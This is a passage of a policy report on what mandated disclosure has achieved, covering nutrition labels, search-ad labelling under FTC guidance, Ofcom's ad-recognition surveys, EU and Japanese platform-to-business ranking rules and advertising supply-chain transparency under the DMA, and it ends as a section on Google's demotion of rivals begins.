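# Transparency duties on large platform and AI companies: what disclosure has achieved and what it implies for frontier AI developers

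## How transparency duties are meant to work

A transparency duty is a legal obligation on a company to give information about its products or conduct to its customers, the public, researchers or a regulator. In 1933, after millions of investors had lost their savings in the 1929 crash, the US Congress began requiring publicly traded companies to report their profits and losses. It later required disclosures about mortgage lending, factory pollution and packaged food. More recently, laws in various countries have required large technology companies to label advertisements, explain their rankings, report the posts they remove and open some of their data to researchers. Since 2025, a few laws, including California's SB 53, have placed similar duties on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

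Transparency duties are attractive partly because they require a company to disclose information without otherwise telling it what to do. Their usual goal is accountability, which exists when someone can demand an explanation from a company, judge it and impose a consequence. Disclosure provides information for that judgment, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will make one or that the company will face consequences if the judgment is unfavorable.

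### Who receives the information

Brookings' *Transparency is essential for effective social media regulation* sorts social media companies' transparency duties into notices to users, public reports and data access for researchers. For technology companies in general, it helps to divide the recipients more finely, because they differ in what they can do with the information.

A consumer can use disclosed information to choose another product or complain. Someone whose post a platform has removed can appeal if the platform tells her which rule she broke. A business customer, such as a shop that sells through an online marketplace, can change its listings once it knows what raises their ranking, and it may have enough money at stake to go to court. The public reads very little of what companies publish, so in practice a duty to publish mostly serves journalists and campaigners, who can embarrass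 a company or lobby for new rules.

Researchers with access to internal data can check what a company says about itself. In an example from Brookings, Twitter studied its own algorithms in 2021 and found that they amplified conservative politicians and media more than others; outside researchers with the data could have confirmed or refuted that. Regulators can see material too sensitive to publish, and they can fine companies. Auditors examine a company's records and decide whether to vouch for them. Ferguson, Mehta and Raman (2025), in *To Create Transparency Regulation for Digital Platforms, Look to Lessons from Other Sectors*, point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a board to oversee company audits. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, both of which had been filing the required reports.

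### From disclosure to changed conduct

Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005), in *From Food to Finance*, describe an "action cycle". People receive new facts and change what they buy or how they vote, and the organization that had to disclose the facts notices this and changes its conduct to win them back. With the legal groundwork included, the path from a duty to a result has five steps:

1. The law requires the facts that its purpose needs.
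2. The company discloses them completely and accurately.
3. Someone in a position to act finds the facts and understands them.
4. That person acts: switches supplier, sues, publishes, fines.
5. The company changes what it does, in the direction lawmakers intended.

A failure at any step can keep the duty from reaching its goal, so the duty may be unlikely to succeed even if each step is likely to work. If each step had an independent 80% chance of working (a number invented for illustration), the duty would reach its goal about a third of the time.

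*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names three places where such duties fall short. The paper is about AI training data, but its terms fit any disclosure law. The *specification gap*, at step 1, is the difference between the information a law requires and the information its purpose would need. For instance, California's training-data law makes developers say whether a dataset includes personal information, but this doesn't tell a person whether her own name is in it. The *enforcement gap*, at step 2, is the difference between what a company must disclose and what it discloses completely and accurately. The *outcome gap*, or impact gap, is the difference between disclosure that complies with the law and a change in what the company does.

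"Outcome gap" is a broad term that covers steps 3, 4 and 5, which need different remedies. A clearer format helps people who cannot understand a disclosure, but not those who understand it and have no alternative.

### The nutrition label

Advocates of AI transparency often cite the US nutrition label as a model, so Shen and colleagues examined it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard labels in 1973, and Congress later required them on packaged food. The labels were meant to reduce heart disease and other chronic illness by helping shoppers choose healthier food, which would give manufacturers a reason to make it.

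Some of the trouble lies in what the rules require. The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015), which summarizes work by the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, gives the example of trans fat. A manufacturer may print "zero" when the food contains up to half a gram, although the FDA has noted that smaller amounts could still pose serious health risks. The FDA's defense is that such small quantities are hard to detect. Inspection would not fix this problem, because the label complies with the law. The labeling duty also left out fast food, restaurant meals and delicatessen food, which made up roughly half of household food spending when Fung, Graham and Weil reviewed the duty in *Full Disclosure* (2007).

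Shen and colleagues report that 48% of products in random samples from 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that the FDA secured only two court injunctions for misleading labels from 1998 to 2008. *Food Labeling* (2008), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, gives fuller figures, which show more accurate labels overall and more enforcement. When the FDA tested 300 randomly selected products in 1994, 87% of all nutrient values were within the permitted range. Vitamins A and C were the least accurate, each out of range in 48% of samples. By 1996 the figure had fallen to 12% for vitamin C but was still 47% for vitamin A. The FDA's actions also led to 21 seizures in fiscal years 1998 to 2007, and from 2002 to 2007 it sent 463 warning letters that cited labeling violations and refused entry to 15,226 imported product lines that had them.

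So it would be wrong to conclude that half of all nutrition labels were false. It is more worrying that the FDA carried out no random tests after 1996, citing limited resources and other priorities. Between 2001 and 2007 the number of domestic food firms it oversaw grew from about 51,000 to more than 65,000, while the number it inspected fell slightly, from 14,721 to 14,566. In 2007 it inspected just 96 foreign firms out of tens of thousands. When GAO tested the FDA's public database of warning letters, more than 220 letters were missing. By 2008 nobody could say how accurate the labels were, which made it hard for the FDA to close the gap in its enforcement.

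Heinzerling (2014), in *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law*, attributes these limits to thin agency budgets, authority scattered among agencies with different missions, and food producers' outsized role in writing the rules. Private lawsuits do not make up for these weaknesses. Federal law allows competitors to sue over deceptive labels, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did against Coca-Cola, but does not allow consumers to do so. Consumers have to rely on state law, where suits are expensive and, in the view of Shen and colleagues, have done little to make labels more reliable overall.

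Many shoppers buy on price and taste and do not consider nutrition labels relevant. Fung and colleagues found that well-educated people with an interest in health did change their purchases, while older and poorer shoppers mostly did not. Dieters watched fat more than total calories and stopped using the labels when they failed to lose weight. Manufacturers mostly kept selling the fatty, salty and sugary products and added low-fat or low-sodium versions beside them, which at least gave shoppers more choice. One study linked the labels to lower body weight among non-Hispanic white women, but Americans' overall consumption of fat, sugar and calories went up.

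Companies can also respond to a disclosure rule in ways that hurt the people it was meant to help. When sesame joined the list of allergens that labels must declare, more products began to list it as an ingredient, which left people with sesame allergies worse off. Shen and colleagues explain that over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty.

### Does mandated disclosure work?

Nutrition labels have had middling results. Fung and colleagues studied eighteen disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure*, fifteen American and three international, and graded eight of the American ones using the published evidence.

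| What organizations had to disclose | Who used it | Grade from Fung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate finances | Investors, analysts, brokers | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles | Diners | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending by race, gender and income | Advocacy groups, bank regulators | Highly effective |
| Nutrition content of packaged food | Some shoppers | Moderately effective |
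| Toxic releases from factories | Congress, regulators, briefly investors | Moderately effective |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Companies buying chemicals, few workers | Moderately effective |
| Heart surgery results by hospital | Some hospitals, few patients | Ineffective |
| Plant closures and mass layoffs | Almost nobody | Ineffective |

One explanation is that disclosure works when the information becomes part of decisions people already make. A diner in Los Angeles sees an A, B or C in a restaurant's window when deciding whether to go in, and there is usually another restaurant nearby. By contrast, a worker who gets sixty days' notice of a plant closure has important information but can do very little about it.

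These grades deserve some caution because they rest on studies from before 2007, and the evidence on restaurants in particular now looks weaker. Fung and colleagues relied on research that credited restaurant hygiene grades with a significant drop in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalyzed the data. They found the same drop in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading, and traced it to a salmonella outbreak that had pushed up the earlier numbers.

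The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) that the whole approach is a mistake. In the law-review version a year later, they attribute the failure to the politics that produce disclosure laws, the incentives of the companies that must comply and, above all, people's limited ability to use what they receive. They add that the duties often harm the people they should protect. Summarizing their later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed" and sometimes leaves people worse off than before. An American taking out a federal home loan, for example, may face fifty different disclosure forms, by Shen and colleagues' count, and those forms have not stopped predatory lending.

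The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* responds that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overstate their case and overlook many cases where disclosure seems to work. Their argument is strongest when the reader is an ordinary person making an occasional, complicated decision. The table above suggests looking for successes where disclosure depends little on such readers, as with several of the policies that Fung and colleagues rated well.

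Mortgage lending is the clearest example. Since 1975 US banks have had to report on their home loans, and the reports now break the lending down by race, gender and income. Few borrowers consult these figures, but advocacy groups have used them to build public cases against particular banks. Bank regulators have used them too, and can act on them because, under the Community Reinvestment Act, they check whether a bank serves its local communities before they approve a merger. Banks tended to improve their lending shortly before they applied to merge. Researchers credit the disclosures with helping to widen Black and minority borrowers' access to mortgages during the 1990s.

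From the late 1980s, US factories had to report their toxic releases. Home buyers and job seekers paid almost no attention to the figures, but some large companies announced cuts of up to 90% as soon as the duty took effect, because they expected bad publicity and stricter regulation. In New York, hospitals with very poor published results for heart surgery improved, although neither patients nor insurers seem to have used the ratings.

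Intermediaries need expertise, money and some leverage over the company to make use of disclosures, and they often lack one of these. All the documented cases of workers benefiting from chemical safety information came from unionized workplaces, and more than 90% of private-sector workplaces in the US had no union. Pressure from experts can also have unintended effects. Some factories achieved "paper reductions" in pollution by changing how they estimated it, and more than half of the heart surgeons surveyed in Pennsylvania said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients once their results were public. Fung and colleagues also found that disclosure systems tend to weaken over time unless organized groups of users defend them. On balance, the evidence favors the view that disclosure can work, and that the best predictor of success is whether a capable recipient with some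 leverage wants the information.

Another objection is that disclosure may serve the company that discloses by giving the illusion of change, which critics call *transparency washing*. Leerssen's *Outside the Black Box* reports the harshest version of this criticism, that governments and companies use transparency as a pretext for avoiding binding rules. One official made the point to Brookings by analogy with pollution, where the state sets a limit on emissions and makes polluters meet it, rather than asking them to describe how their pollution controls work.

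Brookings argues that nobody yet knows what limits to set on social media. Rules about content raise free speech problems, and regulators do not know which remedies work, but disclosure could help them find out. This argument seems right as far as it goes, but it makes disclosure a first stage, and it holds only if a regulator will use the information to write the next rule. Brookings insists on a regulator with the power to define the disclosures and to fine companies that withhold them.

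### Why the duties fall on the largest firms

Lawmakers usually reserve the heaviest disclosure duties for the biggest companies. One reason is cost, since a reporting system that a very large company can easily afford could put a start-up out of business. Leerssen's deeper reason is that a large platform's power rests on knowing what its users see, what they do next, and how changes to the software alter both, while outsiders lack this knowledge. Leerssen draws on Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann, who argue that this concentration of data "deprives society of a crucial resource for producing knowledge about itself".

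Dominance also changes which recipients of a disclosure matter. Hygiene grades depend on diners being able to choose another restaurant, but a dominant platform may have no equivalent competitor. A user who dislikes what a platform discloses, but whose friends or customers are all there, will probably stay. Shen and colleagues see the same difficulty in AI, where most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get and a buyer who objects may find no real alternative. Consumers are therefore often least able to discipline the companies with the most to disclose, which leaves more of that task to regulators, auditors and researchers.

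Two EU laws of 2022 follow this logic. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online intermediaries of every size, from web hosts to social networks, and deals mainly with the content users post and the harm it can do. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The Commission supervises these, and national regulators supervise most of the rest. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 1% for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with competition. It covers "gatekeepers", companies the Commission has designated because other businesses depend on their app stores, search engines, marketplaces or similar services to reach customers. The Commission enforces it and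 can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated infringement.

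## Labels on paid search results

Search engines earn much of their money when people click on ads, which appear among the ordinary results and look a lot like them. In the US, a search engine is expected to make clear which results someone has paid for. This duty is two decades older than the EU laws and covers search engines of every size. It relies on ordinary users to read and understand a label, often in the second or two before they click.

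### A duty without its own statute

In July 2001 Commercial Alert, a US consumer group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about seven companies, among them Microsoft and AOL Time Warner. It alleged that they put ads into their search results without clearly identifying them as ads. The FTC (2002) replied in a staff letter the following June. Staff recommended no formal action, but wrote to search companies explaining what they should disclose to avoid such action later.

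The staff distinguished two ways of selling a result. In *paid placement*, a website pays to rank higher than it otherwise would. In *paid inclusion*, it pays to be included in the search engine's index at all, or to have its pages checked more often, which doesn't necessarily affect its rank. The staff said paid placements needed a label showing that the website had paid for its position. For paid inclusion, a clear and easily found explanation could be enough, unless the payments distorted the ranking. The seven companies ran 12 search sites, 11 of which already separated paid placements from other results. Some of their headings, such as "Spotlight" or "Products and Services," gave little indication that websites had paid to appear there.

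No federal statute specifically requires these labels. The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in general. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, to their detriment. The FTC had already applied this rule to infomercials that looked like independent television programs and ads that looked like magazine articles. FTC staff reasoned that search engines had taught people to expect results ranked by relevance, so an unlabeled paid result could mislead them in the same way. By contrast, EU consumer law has since 2022 explicitly listed undisclosed paid search results among the practices that are always unfair.

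Deception law is flexible enough to cover new products, but it doesn't specify the label's wording, color or size. The regulator must also prove any violation. Mary Engle, then head of the FTC's advertising division, told Search Engine Land (*FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines*) that in any enforcement action "it would be our burden" to show deception. Deception is easier to prove when a company has made a false claim. In 2020, for example, the loan comparison site LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it had sold positions in rankings it called objective.

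Alta Vista, Terra Lycos and AOL first responded to the 2002 letter by saying they already disclosed paid results adequately, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Trade Commission and Trademark Owners Call for Changes*. Consumer WebWatch, a project that assessed websites, then had professional librarians test the 15 leading search engines for six months. It concluded that all 15 could make their disclosures clearer or easier to see. Eight labeled ads with headings that were smaller and duller than the results. Even the librarians had trouble with some of the sites.

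In 2012 Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered search engines since 1996, complained in Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance* that the FTC did not seem to be enforcing its guidance. A year later FTC staff sent new letters to seven general search engines, including Google and Bing, and to 17 specialized ones for shopping, travel and local business. Staff wrote that search engines had "embraced" the 2002 guidance but that compliance had since declined. The FTC's announcement said paid results had become harder to recognize as advertising. The librarians' results suggest that early compliance was weaker than staff described.

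The new advice was more concrete. Staff recommended stronger background shading, a prominent border or both. They also recommended placing the text label above the ads or in their upper left corner, and using the same wording throughout. Voice assistants, they said, should identify any ads they read out. But these were still recommendations. In a covering letter, Engle (2013) asked companies to make any "applicable and necessary adjustments" and promised to keep monitoring. *Search engines not complying with FTC guidelines*, an article in the trade publication Digiday, compared the three largest search engines with the guidance and found room for improvement at all of them.

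### Do people recognize the ads?

Two years after the first FTC letter, only 38% of American search engine users knew that some results were paid, about the same share as two and a half years earlier. These figures come from *Search Engine Users* (Fallows, 2005), which drew on the Pew Internet & American Life Project's telephone interviews with 2,200 adults. Of those who knew, 47% said they could always tell which results were paid, or about one in six of all search engine users. At the time, Google labeled its paid results "sponsored links" and Microsoft used "sponsored sites" (The Washington Times, 2005).

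Those figures depend on people's own opinion of their skill, whereas Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, tests it. Its surveys show adults who use search engines a picture of Google's results for "walking boots" and ask why the top few are there. People can answer that someone paid for these results, that they are the best, or that they are the most popular. Ofcom counts people as correct only if they choose the first answer alone.

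| Year of survey | Correct answer only | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 49% | 1,328 people; orange "Ad" label |
| 2018 | 48% | Start of Ofcom's current series |
| 2020 | 62% | Picture on a screen, previously on a paper card |
| 2023 | 54% | |
| 2024 | 51% | Results marked "sponsored" |
| 2025 | 52% | New survey method |

The 2015 figure comes from ClickZ's *A majority of web users don't recognise ads in search results* and the 2025 figure from Price's *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (2026). Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) concludes that there has been no marked improvement since 2018.

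This may be too generous. Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes report 2020/21* says recognition jumped to 62% because the test moved from paper to screen, which made it more realistic. If so, 2020 is a fairer starting point than 2018. Recognition fell by 11 points over the next four years. Google's label also changed in that period, but the survey cannot show whether that caused the fall.

People aged 16 to 24 did worst in 2024, with only 37% answering correctly compared with 59% of those over 65, so growing up with search engines doesn't seem to help. About four in ten search engine users were confident they could recognize online advertising but answered incorrectly. According to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), 81% of adults in 2025 were confident they could recognize advertising, far more than the 52% who passed the test.

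Ofcom's test is strict because it fails people who think a result is both paid for and the most relevant, though an ad can be both. In 2015, 60% of people recognized that the results were paid, including the 11% who also ticked another answer. The test is also lenient, because Ofcom points people to the ads and includes the right explanation among the answers, which doesn't happen in an ordinary search.

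*An Empirical Investigation On Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues, 2017) reports a December 2013 test of 1,000 people, representative of German internet users. The researchers showed them five pictures of Google results pages and asked them to mark every ad or every unpaid result. On the easiest page, for a search about taxes, 35% got everything right. When the researchers blurred the text so that only the layout was visible, 25.8% did. On a page for "buy laptop," which mixed text ads, picture ads and an unpaid box of shopping results, only 7.6% did. About 91% of the participants had rated their own Google skills as good or very good, but these ratings were mostly unrelated to how well they did.

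The low scores somewhat exaggerate the confusion, because missing one ad counted as failure. On the tax page, about two thirds of people marked only ads, whether or not they found them all. More worryingly, on the two pages where people had to mark the unpaid results, 28% and 29% included at least one ad, even though they had been told to look for the difference.

### Would clearer labels change what people click?

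Under deception law, people's failure to notice an ad matters only if it works to their detriment. Some may not mind, since an ad for walking boots may be just what someone searching for walking boots wants. In a Consumers Union survey that the FTC cited in 2002, 80% of US internet users said that search engines should disclose paid listings. Yet 56% said that such a disclosure would make no difference to whether they used a search engine, and 30% said it would make them less likely to use one.

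There is some evidence that people click on search ads because they mistake them for ordinary results. Lewandowski, Sünkler and Kerkmann (2017), in *Are Ads on Google Search Engine Results Pages Labeled Clearly Enough?*, found that people who could not mark the ads correctly chose ads significantly more often. But the researchers could not control who was confused, and less experienced searchers may simply click whatever is at the top, whether or not they recognize it as an ad.

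In *Advertising Disclosures* (2012), Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist ran an online experiment that replaced the label "Sponsored links" or "Ads" with "Paid Advertisements" for randomly chosen users. These users clicked 25% fewer ads than people who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than people who saw "Ads." The drop was largest in commercial searches and among people with little education or online experience. This suggests that many users click ads they would avoid if they understood the usual labels.

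Navdeep Sahni and Harikesh Nair reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (2020). They ran a field experiment with more than 200,000 users of a mobile restaurant-search service in Asia, varying whether users saw ads and how clearly the ads were labeled. If the usual labels deceived people, users who saw them should have behaved like users who saw no label, but Sahni and Nair found no evidence of this. The ads brought restaurants more business because users noticed a restaurant in an ad and later chose it through its ordinary listing, not because they were tricked into clicking. In a companion paper, *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?* (2020), they found that disclosing that a listing was an ad increased calls to the restaurant by 77%.

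The two results are compatible. A restaurant that pays to advertise may look like one that expects customers to come back, so the label can count in its favor, whereas someone searching the whole web for a loan has more reason to be wary of a lender that paid to appear first. The studies also measured different outcomes. Edelman and Gilchrist counted clicks on ads, and a drop in clicks can mean either that people had been misled before or that the blunter wording put them off. Sahni and Nair tracked whether people went on to contact a restaurant, but they studied only one service with a single kind of product.

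Edelman and Gilchrist's experiment is the closer match for general search engines, and it gives good reason to think that the usual labels mislead some people. But the experiment is old, and Google, the company best placed to repeat it on today's search pages, would lose money if a clearer label reduced clicks.

### How Google's label changed

In 2007 Google put its ads in a colored box, separate from other results. 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights reactions to Ofcom’s Making Sense of Media research* argues that the marking has become less and less clear since then. Late in 2013, a few months after FTC staff asked for stronger shading or borders, Google began replacing the colored background with a small yellow "Ad" tag beside each ad. In 2016 Google made the tag green, similar to the color of the web address next to it, and a year later changed it to a green outline.

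In January 2020 Google redesigned its desktop results again. The tag became the word "Ad" in plain black type, and each unpaid result got its website's small icon in the same position, so paid and unpaid results looked almost alike. After complaints from users and the press, Google said within two weeks that it would experiment with the icons' placement. It removed them from desktop results but kept the black "Ad" tag.

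In 2022 Google began replacing the label "Ad" with "Sponsored," starting on phones. Edelman and Gilchrist found that both of the usual labels drew many more clicks than "Paid Advertisements." If they are right, the change made little difference.

In October 2025, Google began grouping text ads under one larger heading, "Sponsored results," which stays on the screen as the user scrolls past them. Users can collapse the whole group with a new button. This format is closer to what FTC staff recommended in 2013 than most of the formats used in between. Ofcom's 2025 survey ran from late September to late November, while Google was rolling out the new format, so its 52% figure is weak evidence of whether the heading works.

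Google could make all these changes, for better or worse, without asking anyone, because US law leaves the design to the company.

### Ads in AI answers

In 2013 FTC staff wrote that ads should be clearly distinguishable whatever form search took in the future. Ten years later Michael Atleson, an attorney at the agency, applied the principle to chatbots in a blog post, *The Luring Test*. He wrote that generative AI output should clearly distinguish organic from paid content, and that people should know if a commercial relationship is steering an answer toward a product. Like the search letters, the post was guidance, not a binding rule.

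Google shows ads marked "Sponsored" above, below and sometimes inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its results. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with adults in the US who used its free version or its cheapest subscription. If a conversation was related to something an advertiser sold, an ad could appear below the answer, separate from it and marked as sponsored. OpenAI said the ads would not influence the answers.

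Recognition may be much harder when an ad is part of the answer. Brian Tang and colleagues tested this in *GenAI Advertising* (2024) with a chatbot that worked personalized product recommendations into its replies. They assigned 179 people to a version with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. Participants struggled to detect the ads and rated the replies with unlabeled ads more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive. The experiment was small, and OpenAI's ads should be easier to recognize because they are separate from the answer. Researchers could measure how much easier by repeating Ofcom's walking boots test with a ChatGPT answer in place of Google's results.

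A label below a chatbot's answer also discloses less than a label on a search result. On a results page, the user can skip the ads and compare the unpaid results. A chatbot may recommend a single product in its own words, and a "sponsored" box underneath does not show whether money affected that recommendation. OpenAI says it does not, but to check this, a regulator would need the company's records and the ability to test the model with and without the advertising.

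## Rankings, fees and auctions explained to business customers

A shop that sells through Amazon or advertises on Google has far more reason than a shopper to find out how the platform works. Its income depends on where its listing appears and what each click costs, and it can spend an afternoon reading an explanation. Rules in the EU and Japan have given business customers much fuller explanations than the one-word labels that consumers see. How useful these explanations are depends on how specific they are and whether the customer can sell or advertise elsewhere.

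### The "main parameters" rule

The EU's 2019 Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, covers search engines and the services through which businesses reach consumers, such as marketplaces, app stores and hotel booking sites. Under Article 5, a marketplace must set out in its terms and conditions the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. A search engine has no contract with most of the websites it ranks, so it must publish a description of its main parameters and their relative importance instead. Both must explain whether a business can pay to influence its rank, and what effect paying has.

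The description must let a business understand whether and how far the ranking takes account of the characteristics of its goods and their relevance to consumers. But the company need not reveal its algorithm, or anything that would be reasonably certain to help people manipulate the results in ways that harm consumers. Under the Commission's guidelines of December 2020, the company should provide more than a bare list of parameters, but it need not give exact weights.

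Suppose a booking site tells hotels that its main ranking parameters are guest reviews, price and the commission a hotel pays. A hotel learns that a higher commission helps, but not whether two extra percentage points would lift it by one place or twenty, so it cannot work out whether the increase is worth paying. It also has no good way to check the description, because it cannot see how the site scored its competitors.

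This vagueness has a valid reason, since some sellers would buy fake clicks or reviews if they knew exactly how much each one counted. But a platform with something to hide can give the same reason, and sellers cannot tell whether it is the real one.

The regulation's more routine duties may be more useful to a small business. A platform must usually give at least 15 days' notice before it changes its terms, and give reasons when it suspends a seller. It must describe any advantage it gives its own products over those of other sellers. All but the smallest platforms must also run an internal complaints system.

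### Weak enforcement and a proposed repeal

The Commission first reviewed the regulation in September 2023. It found some benefits but concluded that the rules had not reached their full potential. Many platforms' terms fell short of the requirements, and many businesses did not know about their rights under the regulation.

Enforcement was part of the problem, because the regulation left penalties to each member state and did not require a dedicated regulator. Italy tried to enforce the rules by requiring platforms to register with its communications regulator and supply information about themselves. Airbnb, Amazon, Google and others challenged these duties in court, and in May 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not impose them on companies established in another member state. Many of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland or Luxembourg, so the ruling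 limits what regulators elsewhere can do.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package meant to simplify EU digital law (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The Commission reasoned that the DSA and DMA had largely overtaken the older rules.

That is only partly true of ranking. The DSA makes platforms explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems, but the rule does not cover search engines or small platforms. The DMA requires fair and transparent ranking, but only from gatekeepers, and Google's is the only search engine the Commission has designated. A website that gets its visitors from Microsoft's Bing would therefore lose its right to an explanation.

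A paper filed with the Dutch parliament (Officiële Bekendmakingen) warns that after repeal, businesses would also lose advance notice of changed terms and the right to end the contract because of them. It argues for permanent protection, particularly for small and medium-sized firms. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the DMA borrows the regulation's definitions of services such as search engines, and argues that lawmakers would have to renegotiate the DMA before repealing the regulation.

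The package containing the repeal had only reached a joint draft report in the European Parliament by late June 2026, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The regulation stays in force unless Parliament and the member states agree to repeal it.

### Japan's yearly evaluation

Japan passed a similar law in 2020, the Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms, but gave the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) the job of reading what companies disclose. METI designates the largest platforms. It began in 2021 with the marketplaces of Amazon, Rakuten and Yahoo Japan and the app stores of Apple and Google, and added digital advertising in 2022.

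Designated companies must tell business users the main factors behind their search rankings, notify them of changes to terms and explain refusals to deal. Each year they also send METI a report covering their disclosures, complaints and procedures, along with a self-assessment. METI compares the report with information from sellers, app developers and outside experts, then publishes an evaluation. It has also set up help desks where businesses can complain about a platform, so it need not rely on the company's account.

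This arrangement suits recipients with little time or expertise. A seller who cannot tell whether a marketplace has described its ranking accurately can still report that her sales suddenly fell, and METI can see whether many others reported the same thing. In its first evaluation, in December 2022, METI pressed companies to give better explanations of account suspensions and app rejections, among other things.

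METI has little power to go further. Its guidelines on fair treatment are not binding. If a company fails to make a required disclosure, METI can recommend a correction and then order one, but the fine for defying an order is at most one million yen (less than $10,000). METI can also ask Japan's competition authority to investigate. The method therefore relies mainly on companies' wish to avoid public criticism from a ministry they deal with every year.

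Japan decided this was not enough for smartphones. A 2024 law, in full effect since December 2025, bans Apple and Google from obstructing rival app stores and payment systems, among other practices. The penalty is 20% of the relevant sales. The 2020 act is still useful because a ministry that has collected complaints for several years is in a better position to know what to ban. But it is hard to find evidence that the evaluations by themselves got sellers better terms.

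### Following a pound of advertising

Advertisers want to know where their money went, which is a more basic question than how a ranking works. A company that advertises on a news website rarely pays the website directly. It may pay an agency, which uses a *demand-side platform*, software that bids for advertising space. The publisher offers its space through a *supply-side platform*. An auction takes place while the page loads, and each intermediary takes a cut.

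ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers, hired the accountants PwC to trace the money. Their *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) followed spending by 15 large advertisers to 12 publishers. On average, a pound divided like this:

| Where the money went | Pence |
|---|---|
| Publisher | 51 |
| Nobody could say | 15 |
| Data, ad checking and other services for the advertiser | 10 |
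| Demand-side platform | 8 |
| Supply-side platform | 8 |
| Agency | 7 |
| Other services for the publisher | 1 |

PwC suggested several possible explanations for the missing 15 pence, including undisclosed fees, trading between intermediaries and errors in matching records, so the money was not necessarily stolen. PwC could not tell the advertisers which explanation was right, even though they were some of the country's biggest and had agreed to take part.

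The table also makes the industry look better than it should, because it covers only the part of the market with the best records. PwC received records of 267 million ad displays and could follow only 31 million, or 12%, from advertiser to publisher. The missing 15 pence comes from those 31 million displays, and PwC could not calculate the split for the rest.

After the study, trade bodies for advertisers, agencies and publishers agreed on standard data fields and permission forms for audits. When ISBA and PwC repeated the study in 2023, the untraceable share had fallen to 3 pence of each pound spent, and publishers received 65 pence. The samples differed, and better records can shrink the untraceable share without anyone changing what they charge. Still, this is one of the clearer improvements in advertising transparency. It came from large customers who insisted on seeing the data and could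 commission PwC, which a small business spending £200 a month on ads could not have done.

An advertiser can also trace all of its spending and still waste some of it. In 2023 the US Association of National Advertisers found that about 15% of the spending it examined went to "made for advertising" websites, which exist mainly to carry ads. The ISBA studies did not cover ads on Google Search or Facebook, where one company runs the auction, sells the space and reports the results.

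### What the DMA lets advertisers see

Under the DMA, some of what ISBA had to negotiate for is now a right, at least where the intermediary is a gatekeeper. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta are the three gatekeepers for advertising. The Commission decided in February 2026 not to designate Apple's ad service, and had earlier accepted arguments against designating TikTok's and Microsoft's.

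Article 5(9) requires a gatekeeper to give any advertiser who asks a free daily account, for each ad, of the prices and fees the advertiser paid, what the publisher received, and the measures used to calculate these amounts. Article 5(10) gives publishers the same information. Each party can refuse to let the other see its figures, in which case the gatekeeper supplies averages. Article 6(8) requires gatekeepers to open their measuring tools and underlying data so that advertisers and publishers can check for themselves whether ads appeared as promised.

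According to a Commission staff document for the 2026 review of the DMA, the three companies built tools that let advertisers download reports of their bids, payments and the publisher's share, and let publishers see what intermediaries kept. Outside firms can query records of individual ads in secure systems and compare the results with the bills. Commission officials call this a clear step beyond what existed before.

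Some business users, however, told the Commission that the data were too coarse to judge a campaign and too inconsistent to compare platforms, and that gatekeepers cited privacy when they withheld more detail. A publisher must also consent to show its revenue to every advertiser or to none, so one that would share it with a single trusted advertiser has a good reason to refuse. Some member states doubted that the disclosures would achieve their purpose and suggested making gatekeepers' advertising tools work with competitors' tools instead.

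The officials concluded that it was too early to say whether the rules needed to change. The European Commission's study *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks*, published on 29 October 2026, is harsher. It calls the gains since the DMA "piecemeal" and says advertisers and publishers still cannot make informed decisions about where to spend their resources. That includes advertisers who want to avoid funding fraud, illegal content and disinformation.

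These two verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because the officials mostly describe the tools that gatekeepers have introduced, while the study assesses whether customers can make decisions with them. A gatekeeper could supply every report that Article 5(9) requires and still leave an advertiser unable to tell whether a rival would have given better value, because the rival reports different things in a different format. And if the advertiser's money passes through five companies and only one is a gatekeeper, the DMA covers only that company's part of the chain.

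### How Google demoted its rivals

Competition authorities can demand internal documents and data, and two of their cases against Google show how much a company can leave out of its explanations.

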